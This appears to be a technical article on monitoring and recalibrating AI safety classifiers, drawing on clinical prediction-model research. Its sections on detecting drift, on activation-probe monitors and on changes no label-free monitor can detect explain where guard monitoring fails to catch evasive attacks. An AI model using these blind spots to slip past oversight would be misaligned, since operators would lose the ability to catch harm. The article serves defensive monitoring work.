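A team can find more harm for the same effort by reviewing requests with high scores more often. Suppose a classifier passes 10,000,000 requests in a month, of which 1,000 are harmful, and 800 of those are among the 1% with the highest scores. The team reviews 20,000 requests, half of them from that top 1%:

| Passed requests | Number | Harmful | Reviewed | Harmful requests found, on average | Weight of each |
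| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest 1% of scores | 100,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 80 | 10 |
| All others | 9,900,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 990 |

A simple random sample of 20,000 requests would contain about two harmful ones, while this sample contains about 80. Harmful requests make up 0.4% of the sample but only 0.01% of all requests, so to estimate the true share, the team has to weight each request by the inverse of its chance of selection. A request from the top group had a one in ten chance, so it counts as ten.

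The estimate is least reliable for harmful requests that score low. In 82% of such samples, reviewers would find nothing harmful in the large, low-scoring group, and the team would estimate 800 harmful requests in total. Finding one there would raise the estimate to about 1,790, because it would count as 990. By the rule of three, finding none in 10,000 reviews is compatible with almost 3,000 harmful requests in that group. If a new kind of attack added 1,000 low-scoring harmful requests, doubling the total, there would still be a 30% chance of finding none in the group. Almost all the insecure code in Feng and colleagues' tests would have been in the low-scoring group.

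### Following calibration as labels arrive

Hospitals have an advantage here, because many outcomes enter their records anyway. Thirty days after an operation, a hospital usually knows whether the patient has died. The monitoring system in *Emerging algorithmic bias* used such records to follow the calibration of three surgical risk models over 1.57 million operations. It works in four steps:

1. The system keeps a calibration curve with an intercept a and a slope b, as in the regression described earlier. The curve gives the current best estimate of the true risk behind each prediction.
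2. When the outcome of a case arrives, the system moves the curve slightly towards it. Let L be the log-odds of the model's prediction, q the probability on the curve, and y the outcome (1 or 0). In the simplest version, a increases by η(y − q) and b by η(y − q)L, where η is a small step size. The actual system also adjusts the step size as it goes.
3. It records the gap between the model's prediction and the curve. This gap is the calibration error for that case.
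4. An algorithm called adaptive windowing (ADWIN) checks whether these errors have grown.

With ADWIN, the team doesn't have to decide how much past data to compare with. Menelaus' *Concept Drift Detector Examples*, the documentation of a software library, explains that the algorithm keeps a window that grows with each new value. When the averages of an older and a newer part of the window differ by enough, the algorithm drops old values until the difference is small enough again. The surgical system raised an alarm only if the errors had increased, so an improvement in calibration did not trigger an update. After an alarm, the system recalibrated the model using the recent cases whose values remained in the window.

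A simpler design uses a window of fixed length. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models*, a study that predicted which people in hospital with COVID-19 would survive, checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, moved the window forward 500 patients at a time, and updated a model whenever its miscalibration passed a threshold. The updated models always did better than the original ones through several waves of the pandemic.

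Both designs need many more events than a safety team is likely to have. About 1% of the surgical patients died, so the mortality model's data included some 15,000 deaths. If a team randomly reviewed as many requests over ten years as there were patients, and one in 10,000 requests was harmful, the sample would contain about 157 harmful ones. A window of 2,000 requests would usually contain none.

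### Tests that can run all the time

Repeated checking also makes false alarms more likely. If a team runs an ordinary test at the 5% level every week on a classifier that hasn't changed, and the weekly tests are independent, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Sequential tests are designed for continuous checking and keep the false alarm rate under control.

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, built such a test from the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a standard tool of industrial quality control. The user first chooses an error worth detecting quickly, such as a doubling of the odds of harm at every score. Each labelled case then adds to a running total the logarithm of a ratio: how probable its outcome is if the odds have doubled, divided by how probable it is if the predictions are still right. For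 a prediction p, this comes to

ln 2 − ln(1 + p) if the case is harmful, and −ln(1 + p) if it is harmless.

With a prediction of 0.1, a harmful case adds 0.60 and a harmless one subtracts 0.10. The total tends to fall while the predictions are right and to rise once the odds of harm have doubled. It never goes below zero, so a long period of accurate predictions does not delay a later alarm.

To set the alarm limit, the method simulates thousands of outcomes for the same cases, assuming every prediction is correct. It sets the limit at each step so that only a chosen share of the simulated totals exceed it. In tests with a share of 0.5%, which should give one false alarm every 200 steps, calibrated predictions led to an alarm every 205 to 234 steps on average. The alarm came after an average of 37 cases when Franck and colleagues doubled the odds, and after 28 when they made the predictions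 too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.5.

They also trained an image classifier to distinguish vehicles from animals without showing it any planes or birds. After recalibration, the chart raised no alarm during 8,000 familiar images. It then raised one after 47 images of planes and birds, even though they had set it to give a false alarm only about once in 100,000 images.

The chart needs only predictions and outcomes, so a customer could run it on a commercial classifier whose scores have been converted to probabilities. Franck and colleagues present this as an advantage over the dynamic calibration curves, which they say are limited to logistic regression. They seem to be wrong about that limit, since the surgical models were random forests.

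The delays in the simulations were short because the predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which made events common. If every prediction is 0.0001, a labelled case provides about a thousandth as much evidence that the odds have doubled, and the delay grows from dozens of cases to tens of thousands. Flagged requests are far more informative. In the earlier example, 8% of them were harmful, and at that rate each label provides about two-thirds as much evidence as a case in the simulations. A team that labels a few flagged requests every day could therefore soon notice a change in the share of its flags that are correct, but it would learn nothing about the harmful requests that the classifier misses.

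A CUSUM chart is most sensitive to the error that the user specified. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2023) developed a calibration test that instead estimates the shape of the error from the data. The test works by betting against the claim that the forecasts are calibrated. If they are calibrated, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, so a stake that grows to 20 times its original size is strong evidence against calibration, equivalent to a p-value of 0.05. If each bet depends only on earlier cases, the chance of the stake ever growing that much when the forecasts are calibrated is at most 5%, however often the team looks.

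### Watching the scores without labels

A classifier scores every request, so its scores are available without extra data collection. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 90% of the earlier scores were below 0.1 and only 60% of the recent ones are, the statistic is at least 0.30. Leong set the alarm threshold for each classifier using 50 streams in which nothing had changed.

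The test covered four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, and five kinds of change, such as paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish and collections of known jailbreaks. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of the new kind. In 694 of 800 streams (86.8%), the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. It raised an alarm in all 800 streams, so the 106 failures were false alarms rather than missed changes. With the shorter window, the average detection delay was 40 prompts.

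This test is much easier than monitoring real traffic because the traffic went from entirely harmless to almost entirely harmful in a single step. Even a classifier that recognised every harmful prompt would have set off the alarm, so the detection rate measures how well the monitor detects a change in the scores. Leong states that it doesn't measure a loss of accuracy.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. In a simulation with one classifier, the monitor detected 80% of changes only once the new kind of prompt made up 20% of traffic. A CUSUM test on the scores reached the same detection rate at 4% of traffic, but took about 930 prompts. Mathematically, the underlying KS gap cannot grow by more than the share of traffic that has changed. If harmful requests go from one to two in 10,000, the gap grows by at most 0.0001, which is far too little to show in a window of 100 scores.

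Varied but harmless traffic also causes false alarms. When Leong tested one classifier on harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. An operator has to set the threshold using traffic as varied as the traffic being monitored. Leong also tried a betting test on the scores, which needed no separate threshold for each classifier and raised false alarms in at most 1% of harmless streams, but was less sensitive for some classifiers. When the new prompts rose gradually to 20% of traffic, the betting test detected 13% of the changes in Llama Guard 3's scores, compared with 97% for the KS monitor.

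Even a real change in the scores doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier has become less accurate. If a new product feature moves typical harmless scores from 0.02 to 0.05 and the threshold is 0.5, the distribution changes but every verdict stays the same. A wave of attacks that the classifier catches also changes the distribution. The classifier can also miss more harm without any change in the distribution, if an attack gets the same low scores as ordinary requests.

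Unlabelled signals can still be a reason to investigate. According to *Emerging algorithmic bias*, changes in patients early in the COVID-19 pandemic led to 43% more alerts from one sepsis model and its temporary shutdown. Counting alerts was enough to show that something had changed. Franck and colleagues suggest asking, after any alarm, whether someone has updated the model, whether conditions differ from those in training, and whether new kinds of cases have appeared.

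### Reusing old labels for new traffic

Leong also tested a way to adapt after an alarm without collecting new labels. It builds on conformal prediction, which gives each request a set of possible labels instead of a single label. The method uses labelled cases to choose how large these sets must be to contain the true label for, say, 90% of requests. If the set contains both "safe" and "unsafe", or neither, the system abstains and can pass the request to a person.

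The 90% figure holds only while new requests resemble the labelled ones. After a change, the usual remedy is to give more weight to old labelled requests that resemble the new ones. To find the weights, Leong trained a logistic regression to distinguish old requests from new ones by their embeddings, and limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10.

For three of the four classifiers, this reweighting had almost no effect. Their embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and Leong had only a few hundred examples, so the regression could separate old cases from new ones perfectly. Every old case then looked completely unlike the new traffic and got the same minimum weight of 0.1, which is equivalent to no reweighting. The failure is easy to overlook because the effective sample size, a common diagnostic, was at its maximum of 300, which is normally a good sign.

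Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised the share of Llama Guard 3's label sets that contained the true label from 55.5% to 88.5% on the jailbreak collections. Leong did not test this remedy on the other kinds of change. A more serious limitation is that all the old labelled cases were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so no weighting of the old cases can show how a classifier scores harmful ones.

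### Estimating whether each verdict is wrong

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) monitors the estimated probability that each verdict is wrong, a quantity closer to accuracy. The method trains small probes on a guard model's internal activations, using examples labelled according to the operator's own policy. Because it needs access to those activations, it suits operators who run the guard themselves. The probes can work because a guard model starts as a general language model, and its activations may still contain information that safety training trained it not to use.

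The method has one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" verdicts. The signs of an error may differ between the two, because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm and a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. A single estimate for both can also be badly calibrated for the less common verdict. Suppose at some score 95% of "safe" verdicts and 70% of "unsafe" verdicts are right, and 90% of the verdicts at that score are "safe". A combined estimate would be 92.5%, which is 2.5 points too low for "safe" verdicts and 22.5 points too high for "unsafe" ones.

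Sandoval and Topcu compared separate and shared probes on three guard models and two datasets. Separate probes agreed with the policy labels more often in all 60 comparisons, by an average of 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain came from training separate probes. Adding separate calibration for each verdict changed average agreement by less than 0.03 points.

The operator can use the estimates to correct the guard by reversing any verdict that is more likely wrong than right. This caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the guards had missed, but some guards also blocked more harmless items. For Llama Guard 3 on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, it caught 70% of the missed harmful items and raised the share of harmless items blocked from 4.9% to 8.0%.

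The activations matter most for confident mistakes. When the probes used only the guard's own score, they caught just 22% of the harmful items that Llama Guard 3 had missed. An audit team with access to the activations could use probe estimates to choose which passed requests to review, which would partly address the weakness of sampling by score.

### The alarm

For "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately, the monitor counts how many have an estimated probability of being correct that is below 0.5, and how many are below 0.95. It compares these counts with their rates in 2,000 items of normal traffic, using a sequential test similar to the CUSUM chart. Separate counts help show whether the classifier is missing harm, which first appears among the "safe" verdicts, or blocking needlessly, which first appears among the "unsafe" ones.

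Sandoval and Topcu tested the monitor with Llama Guard 3 on the WildGuardMix dataset. They simulated ten campaigns, each consisting of items from one category, such as fraud or disinformation, that they had left out of the probes' training data. The campaign's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They ran each campaign ten times, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. At the time of the alarm, the campaign made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. Its harmful items made up somewhat less, because each category also included items that the policy allowed.

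At that rate of increase, about 420 campaign items would have arrived before a typical alarm. A campaign that stayed at 1% of traffic might never trigger an alarm, because the test is designed to ignore increases too small to distinguish from uncertainty about the normal rate. The monitor raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 streams without a campaign.

A KS monitor on the guard's scores did nearly as well. It also detected all 100 campaigns, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in the same 90 streams. For detection alone, the simpler monitor looks like the better choice. The probes' main advantage is that an operator can retrain them after an alarm without changing the guard.

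### Repair after an alarm

After an alarm, the operator labels 300 recent items, retrains the probes on them and tests the result on 300 other labelled items. The repair passes if the share of harmful items caught and the share of harmless items blocked are no more than five percentage points worse than before the campaign. If it fails, the operator labels another 300 items for training, up to 1,200. A repair passed within this budget in 79 of 100 simulated episodes, including 64 at the first attempt, and the median number of labels used was 600. With as many labels as the dataset could supply, a repair passed in 87 episodes.

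These figures probably overstate how much the retraining achieved. The new probes caught more harm than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 successful repairs, the same amount in 27 and less in eight. The median improvement was 1.4 points. The test is also noisy. One test set had 47 harmful items, fewer than half the minimum that Van Calster and colleagues cite, so a single item changed the share caught by 2.1 points.

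That noise affected the one episode in which Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the guard itself as a last resort. Fine-tuning raised the share of harm the guard caught by 6.3 points, but it usually made the guard block too many harmless items until they added retrained probes. However, the original guard and probes also passed when they tested them on 2,820 items instead of 300, so the fine-tuning may have been unnecessary.

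The small label budget also depends on how common harm is in the dataset. In ordinary traffic with one harmful request in 10,000, a sample of 300 would have only about a 3% chance of including a harmful request, so the operator could not retrain or test the probes.

Repeated repairs can also make the monitor miss new campaigns. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences of campaigns, and after each successful repair they added the campaign to the traffic that the monitor treats as normal. In two sequences, the last campaign caused no alarm. By then, earlier campaigns made up 54% of "normal" traffic in one sequence and 43% in the other, so another campaign hardly changed the counts. Without an alarm, nobody labels anything, and the operator cannot tell whether the guard is working or failing.

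### Using an AI judge for the labels

The labels in this study came from a language model, GPT-5-Nano, which applied the written policy to every item. It agreed with the datasets' human labels on 92% of items in PKU-SafeRLHF and 93% in WildGuardMix. Because the same judge supplied the labels for training and for testing, Sandoval and Topcu also measured the results against the human labels:

| Guard and dataset | Agreement with the judge, before and after correction | Agreement with human labels, before and after correction |
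| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 89.2% → 92.2% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 91.7% → 92.3% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81.3% → 91.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 95.0% → 94.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 98.7% → 95.7% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 90.3% → 93.8% |

The correction moved every guard closer to the judge, which helped the guards that had agreed with people less than the judge did. On WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard already agreed with people more than the judge did, and the correction reduced their agreement with people, though only slightly for Llama Guard 3. WildGuard had an unusual advantage there because its developers had trained it on much of that data. But the alarm and repair experiments all used Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardMix.

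An AI judge could still make large audits practical if people check what it flags. Suppose a judge reads 1,000,000 passed requests, 100 of them harmful, and it catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Counting every flagged request as harmful would give a total of about 10,000, a hundred times too many. If people then read everything it flagged, they would find 90 real cases in about 10,100 requests, with roughly a hundredth of the work of reading everything. They would miss the other ten, along with any new attack that fools both the guard and the judge. People would have to review a random sample of what the judge considers safe to estimate how much it misses, and they would again need thousands of reviews to rule out even a moderate rate of harmful requests.

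### Changes that no label-free method can detect

Every label-free method relies on signals such as scores, activations or the text of requests. The amount of harm depends on how often each combination of signals occurs and what share of the requests with that combination is harmful. Unlabelled data can show only how often each combination occurs. If the harmful share changes while those frequencies stay the same, no label-free test will raise an alarm more often than before.

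Suppose 1% of requests score between 0.3 and 0.5, just below the threshold, and one in 1,000 of these is harmful. People then start using a common phrase as a code for something dangerous, and the harmful share rises to one in 50. If the requests look the same as before, so do their scores and activations. The classifier now passes 20 times as many harmful requests from this group, and no monitor of the requests, scores or activations can detect the change.

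Estimating errors from activations does not avoid this limit. Sandoval and Topcu prove that the average of their error estimates equals the true error rate if the probes are calibrated on current traffic, but drift can break that condition. They acknowledge that the guard can get worse without any alarm if the monitored counts stay the same. EuroSCORE's predictions of mortality rose while actual mortality fell, so anyone who had only the predictions would have concluded that heart surgery was becoming more dangerous.

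A change of policy is easier to handle, because the operator knows when it happens. Reviewers can relabel a stored sample of requests under the new rules and compare the new labels with the old scores. To notice unannounced changes, the operator needs to keep labeling new requests from every range of scores, including requests that no monitor has marked as unusual. In the coded-phrase example, reviewing 300 requests with scores between 0.3 and 0.5 would find about six harmful ones, whereas the same number of reviews before the change would usually have found none.

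## What should be changed when a classifier is miscalibrated?

When a classifier is miscalibrated, its operator can change anything from a single threshold to the whole model. In the table, logit(p) is the log-odds of the old score p, and p′ is the corrected score.

| Change | Formula | What it can repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move the threshold | Scores stay the same | Too many or too few flags |
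| Refit the intercept | logit(p′) = a + logit(p) | Scores that are all too high or all too low |
| Refit intercept and slope | logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p) | The same, and scores that are too extreme or too timid |
| Isotonic regression | p′ = any non-decreasing function of p | Errors that differ along the scale |
| Re-estimate some weights | New values for chosen weights | Inputs whose relation to harm has changed |
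| Add inputs | logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p) + c × new input | Harm that the old inputs do not reveal |
| Retrain | A new model | Any of these, with enough suitable data |

The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats the rule that the unchanged model should be measured on the new data before any update. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the update helped.

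### Moving the threshold

A new threshold is quick to set and easy to reverse. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes two ways to choose one for a guard that scores texts from 0 to 100. A deployer can use preset thresholds of 20 for a strict policy, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one, or label a small sample and choose the threshold with the highest F1. The second method adapts to local rules, but its result depends on the share of harmful texts in the sample.

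Moving the threshold only works if the scores vary. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs only a label with one that reasons before it answers. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so moving the threshold between those values would change almost none of its decisions. When limited to 1% false positives, it kept about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful cases caught).

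Changing the threshold also leaves the scores miscalibrated, so a second team that uses them for another purpose has to find and correct the error again.

### When only the base rate has changed

Suppose harmful requests become rarer, but harmful and harmless requests each look the same as before. Statisticians call this label shift. The odds behind a calibrated score are the base-rate odds multiplied by that score's likelihood ratio, and under label shift only the base-rate odds change. The operator can therefore divide out the old ones and multiply by the new ones, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives:

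new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)],

where π₀ is the old base rate (one half in the earlier benchmark example) and π₁ the new one.

If the share of requests that are harmful falls from 1% to 0.1%, the base-rate odds fall from 1/99 to 1/999, so the odds for each score are multiplied by 99/999, or about 0.099. A score of 0.50 that was right at the old base rate has odds of 1, so its new odds are about 0.099 and its new probability is about 0.09. A score of 0.90 becomes 0.47, and 0.99 becomes 0.91. The correction subtracts 2.31 from the log-odds of every score, which makes it an intercept update with a = −2.31. An operator who prefers to leave the scores alone can get the same decisions by raising a threshold of 0.50 to 0.91.

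The formula gives wrong answers if the original scores are miscalibrated, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that overconfident scores need calibrating first. If a guard gives a score of 0.99 to requests that are harmful 60% of the time, the formula lowers the score to 0.91, but the true probability of harm after the change is about 0.13.

Correcting for a new base rate also fails if more than the base rate has changed. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) gives a partial check. Label shift, in which only the base rate changes, cannot change the AUROC, so a clear change in the AUROC rules it out. But an unchanged AUROC doesn't prove label shift. Shire and Kim's probes kept almost the same AUROC when an update to the guarded model, rather than a new base rate, moved their scores.

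Two examples from Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, show that adjusting predictions only for a change in the base rate can correct too little or too much. One model predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent rather than important enough to treat. In the hospital patients used to build the model, 20% of the cancers were indolent, compared with 49% among 278 men from a screening programme. Adjusting for that change multiplies the predicted odds by about 4, but matching the men's actual results required multiplying them by 13. The other model predicts death within six months of a brain injury. Mortality was 24% in the original data and 34% in the new patients, yet the predictions were right on average because the new patients' ages and injuries already explained the difference. The base-rate adjustment would have unnecessarily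 raised their predicted odds of death by more than 60%.

An operator can estimate the new base rate without labels. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) recommends calibrating the scores and then running an older algorithm. The algorithm starts from the old base rate, corrects every score, takes the average corrected score as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate settles. This method is less promising for rare harms. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, an average error of 0.0001 in the scores of harmless requests is as large as the base rate.

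### Refitting the intercept and slope

With labelled cases, the operator no longer has to assume label shift. They can refit the intercept by choosing a so that the average corrected score equals the share of harmful cases in the sample. When harm is rare, the standard error of a is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of harmful cases. With 100 harmful cases, the estimated correction to the odds is accurate to within about 20%, but with 14, the true correction could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.7 times the estimate. Vergouwe and colleagues assume a random sample, so a team that labels mostly high-scoring cases has to weight them as in the earlier audit example.

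Refitting the slope as well corrects scores that are too extreme (b below 1) or not extreme enough (b above 1). In the brain injury example, b was 1.25. Platt scaling, a machine learning method, fits the same kind of curve to a classifier's raw output and is identical to this method when that output is the log-odds. Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 0 and b = 1/T. It always leaves 0.5 unchanged, so no temperature T could turn 0.50 into 0.09 in the example above.

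Temperature scaling suits a guard that is overconfident in both directions. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a single temperature cut the label-only guard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.3% to 1.5%. But a low ECE can hide errors near the threshold, as *Confidently Wrong* (2026) also notes, so the operator still has to check the scores there after a refit.

### Isotonic regression

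A correction with only two parameters can't fix every calibration curve. For example, a guard might be well calibrated up to a score of 0.6 and badly overconfident above it. Isotonic regression can handle such cases because it assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It sorts the labelled cases by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed risk goes down as the score goes up.

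Suppose four groups of equal size have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and 5%, 12%, 9% and 40% of their cases are harmful. The third group has a higher score than the second but a lower rate of harm, so isotonic regression merges the two and gives both a probability of 10.5%. The result is a step function with as many steps as the data support. When there are few harmful cases, the steps reflect chance, and the probability for the top step, where most of the decisions are made, may depend on a handful of labels.

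### Why remapping cannot repair a bad ranking

Suppose a harmful request scores 0.2 and a harmless one 0.3. Recalibrating with an increasing function keeps them in that order, so every threshold that flags the harmful request also flags the harmless one. Every other pair also keeps its order, so the AUROC and the combinations of error rates available to the operator stay the same. Isotonic regression can turn some wrongly ordered pairs into ties, which may raise the AUROC slightly, but it can't put them in the right order.

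Medical results agree. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, reviewed 15 studies that tried to protect clinical models from changes over time. Recalibration restored calibration in all seven studies that used it, but often did not improve discrimination. The three studies that reported worse discrimination all used data from one hospital. Where a new record-keeping system had caused the problem, refitting the model on the previous year's data helped. Repairing the inputs instead of the scores, by having clinicians group the old and new data fields by what they measured, also helped.

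Using different corrections for different groups can change the overall ranking, because the group becomes a new input. If the harmful request scored at 0.2 is in Swahili and the harmless one scored at 0.3 is in English, a higher intercept for Swahili could put them in the right order.

### Changing the model

The next step is to re-estimate only the weights that have changed. *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* (Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which the analyst multiplies all the old weights by a common slope, tests which still fit the new data badly, and re-estimates those. A further step is to add predictors that the original model lacked.

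*Developing clinical prediction models* notes that these strategies also apply to machine learning, although most descriptions of them concern regressions. For a guard model with billions of weights, an operator can fit a small regression that takes the model's log-odds as one input, along with others such as the product a request came from or how unfamiliar the text is. A linear probe is small enough to refit completely, and Duan's new probes recovered most of what the old ones had lost after fine-tuning.

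Retraining can repair the classifier's ranking, but it needs more data than the other fixes and can damage what the old model did well. Piet and colleagues tested one form of retraining, weekly self-training, while Sandoval and Topcu retrained only the probes around a fixed guard.

### How much to change

More extensive updates can correct more errors, but they are also more likely to fit chance patterns. *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models* (Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues, 2004) compared ways of updating an existing model of death within 30 days of a heart attack. It used samples ranging from 200 patients (14 deaths) to 10,000 patients (700 deaths) and tested each updated version on other patients. Less extensive updates were preferable. The paper recommends re-estimating individual weights only with large samples and shrinkage, which pulls each new weight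 part of the way back towards its recalibrated value.

Vergouwe and colleagues turned this trade-off into a procedure called closed testing:

1. Choose a significance level, such as 5%.
2. Compare a fully refitted model with the original. If it does not fit the new data significantly better, keep the original.
3. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with an intercept update. If it is not significantly better, adopt the intercept update.
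4. Otherwise, compare it with an update of intercept and slope. Adopt that update if the refitted model is not significantly better, and the refitted model if it is.

Each comparison uses a likelihood ratio test to check whether the refitted model makes the observed outcomes more probable by more than fitting the extra parameters would achieve by chance.

In the prostate example, the fully refitted model matched the data far better than the original (p < 0.001) but not significantly better than the intercept update (p = 0.40), so the procedure chose the intercept update. A full refit would have been overfitted, with a calibration slope of 0.86 after correction for testing on the same men. Its AUROC was 0.75, the same as before refitting. When only the first 100 men were used for the refit, the slope was 0.76.

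Closed testing checks whether an improvement is real, but not whether it is large enough to matter. In another example, a model that detects serious bacterial infections in children with fever was already close to calibrated, with an intercept of −0.18 and a slope of 0.96. With data from 2,019 new patients, the procedure still selected a full refit, which raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.77. With millions of labels, it would nearly always recommend retraining, so a provider also needs to decide in advance how much improvement justifies a new model.

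An operator can also use different data for different parts of the model. *Temporal recalibration for improving prognostic model development and risk predictions* (Booth, Riley and colleagues, 2020) estimated the weights of a colon cancer model from ten years of patients but its baseline risk from only the last two. For patients diagnosed the following year, the standard model predicted 17% too many deaths within ten years, while the recalibrated model predicted 9% too many. Both had an AUROC of 0.788. Estimating everything from the last two years gave almost the same calibration but made the weights about half as precise. A safety team could keep old attacks in its training data and set the intercept from recent traffic.

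### Updating once or continually

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, applied five strategies to a model of death within a year of a lung transplant. They updated it every quarter for six years, each time using only the latest quarter's patients, and tested it on the next quarter's:

| Strategy | Updates | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope |
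| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Refit the intercept | 24 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Refit intercept and slope | 24 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Closed testing | 12 | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Refit everything | 24 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

The full refit estimated 15 numbers from about 60 deaths each quarter, and its predictions became so extreme that they had almost no relation to the true risk. Closed testing didn't prevent this, because five of its 12 updates were full refits. With two years between updates, and so eight times as much data for each, the full refit's slope rose to 0.57 and its Brier score improved to 0.114. The simple recalibrations did well with any amount of data.

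The study probably exaggerates the benefit of frequent updates. A patient's one-year outcome isn't known for a year, but the study used each quarter's outcomes to update the model for the next quarter. In a real transplant programme, the updates would have lagged by at least a year.

*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (Tanner, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) compared one-time and quarterly updates in simulations. Quarterly updates kept the model better calibrated when the death rate was rising or falling steadily. When nothing was changing, updating the model left it slightly worse calibrated than not updating it, because each update added some noise.

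The paper also tested Bayesian updating, a compromise between recalibrating and refitting. It treats the old weights as a starting estimate with a known uncertainty and moves them as far as the new data justify. A "forgetting factor" below 1 increases that uncertainty, so old data gradually lose influence. This method did best in most of the simulations, including those where a new treatment appeared and few events had accumulated.

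The same team's real example shows how recalibration can backfire. They fitted a model of the risk of catching and dying from COVID-19 to records from the first months of 2020, then updated it every three months. When they recalibrated the intercept on data from August to October, a quiet period in Britain, about 24 times as many people died in the following winter wave as the model predicted. About 1.8 times as many died as the original, never-updated model predicted. The refitted and Bayesian models were almost exactly right. Both also used local infection rates as an input, so their predictions could change with the wave. But in the next three months, both predicted about three times as many deaths as occurred, and the original model was more accurate than either.

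The same problem can affect safety classifiers, because attacks come in waves too. An intercept refitted during a quiet month makes every score too low when the next attack campaign starts.

Operators can also update only when there is a reason to. *Implementation of a dynamic model updating pipeline provides a systematic process* (Tanner, Diaz-Ordaz and Keogh, 2024) compared two policies for updating a model of five-year survival with cystic fibrosis over ten yearly rounds. The proactive policy built candidate models every year and accepted one if it was better on at least one measure and not worse by more than a set margin on any other. The reactive policy updated only after a trigger, such as a calibration intercept more than 0.1 from zero, a 2% fall in the AUROC or the arrival of a new predictor.

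The proactive policy changed the model in nine years and the reactive policy in six. In the four years when the reactive policy made no changes, its model was slightly better calibrated than the proactive policy's model. Neither policy improved ranking much. In the final year, the proactive policy's model had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.91 for the model that was never updated.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) proposes a similar trigger for guards that check AI agents' actions. The operator measures how far the mix of actions has shifted and recalibrates only when the shift approaches the point where the old threshold would exceed its error budget. Suppose the guard lets harmful actions through in 0.5% of cases and the budget is 2%. If the error rate for each type of action stays the same, the overall error rate will stay within the budget as long as less than 1.5% of cases move from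 some types to others.

Every update also causes problems for users. Jenkins and colleagues point out that when the heart-disease score QRISK gets its yearly update, patients' calculated risks jump overnight although their health has not changed. Customers of a moderation service have the same problem when an update changes the scores, because they chose their thresholds using the old ones.

### The case against reflexive recalibration

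Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues argue in *Against reflexive recalibration* (2025) that the first response to miscalibration should be to find its cause. They define reflexive recalibration as any mathematical adjustment made without considering why the predictions were wrong. They argue that such an adjustment makes a bad model look good but doesn't show where either the original or the adjusted model should be used.

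Their main example is a model of cancer recurrence, Model X, built at Hospital A. Hospital B finds it miscalibrated and recalibrates it to make Model X*. The cause is that the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently. Which model is better depends on facts that the recalibration ignored:

- If Hospital A's approach is typical, most other hospitals should use Model X.
- If Hospital B's approach is typical, most should use Model X*.
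- If both approaches are common, each hospital should choose the model that matches its own.
- If there is a third common approach, it needs a third model.
- If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's approach, even Hospital B should keep Model X.

Swaminathan and colleagues also object to the usual advice to recalibrate for "local" conditions. Nobody has defined how local the data must be, and separate studies at every hospital are unrealistic, since some 5,000 American hospitals have intensive care units, many with fewer than five beds. Finding the cause of miscalibration is often more useful than recalibrating for each site. One prostate cancer model underestimated risk partly because its developers had asked every patient about family history, while ordinary medical records tend to include only the serious cases, so a family history in those records is a stronger warning sign. Anyone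 who knows this can apply it at a new hospital without collecting more data.

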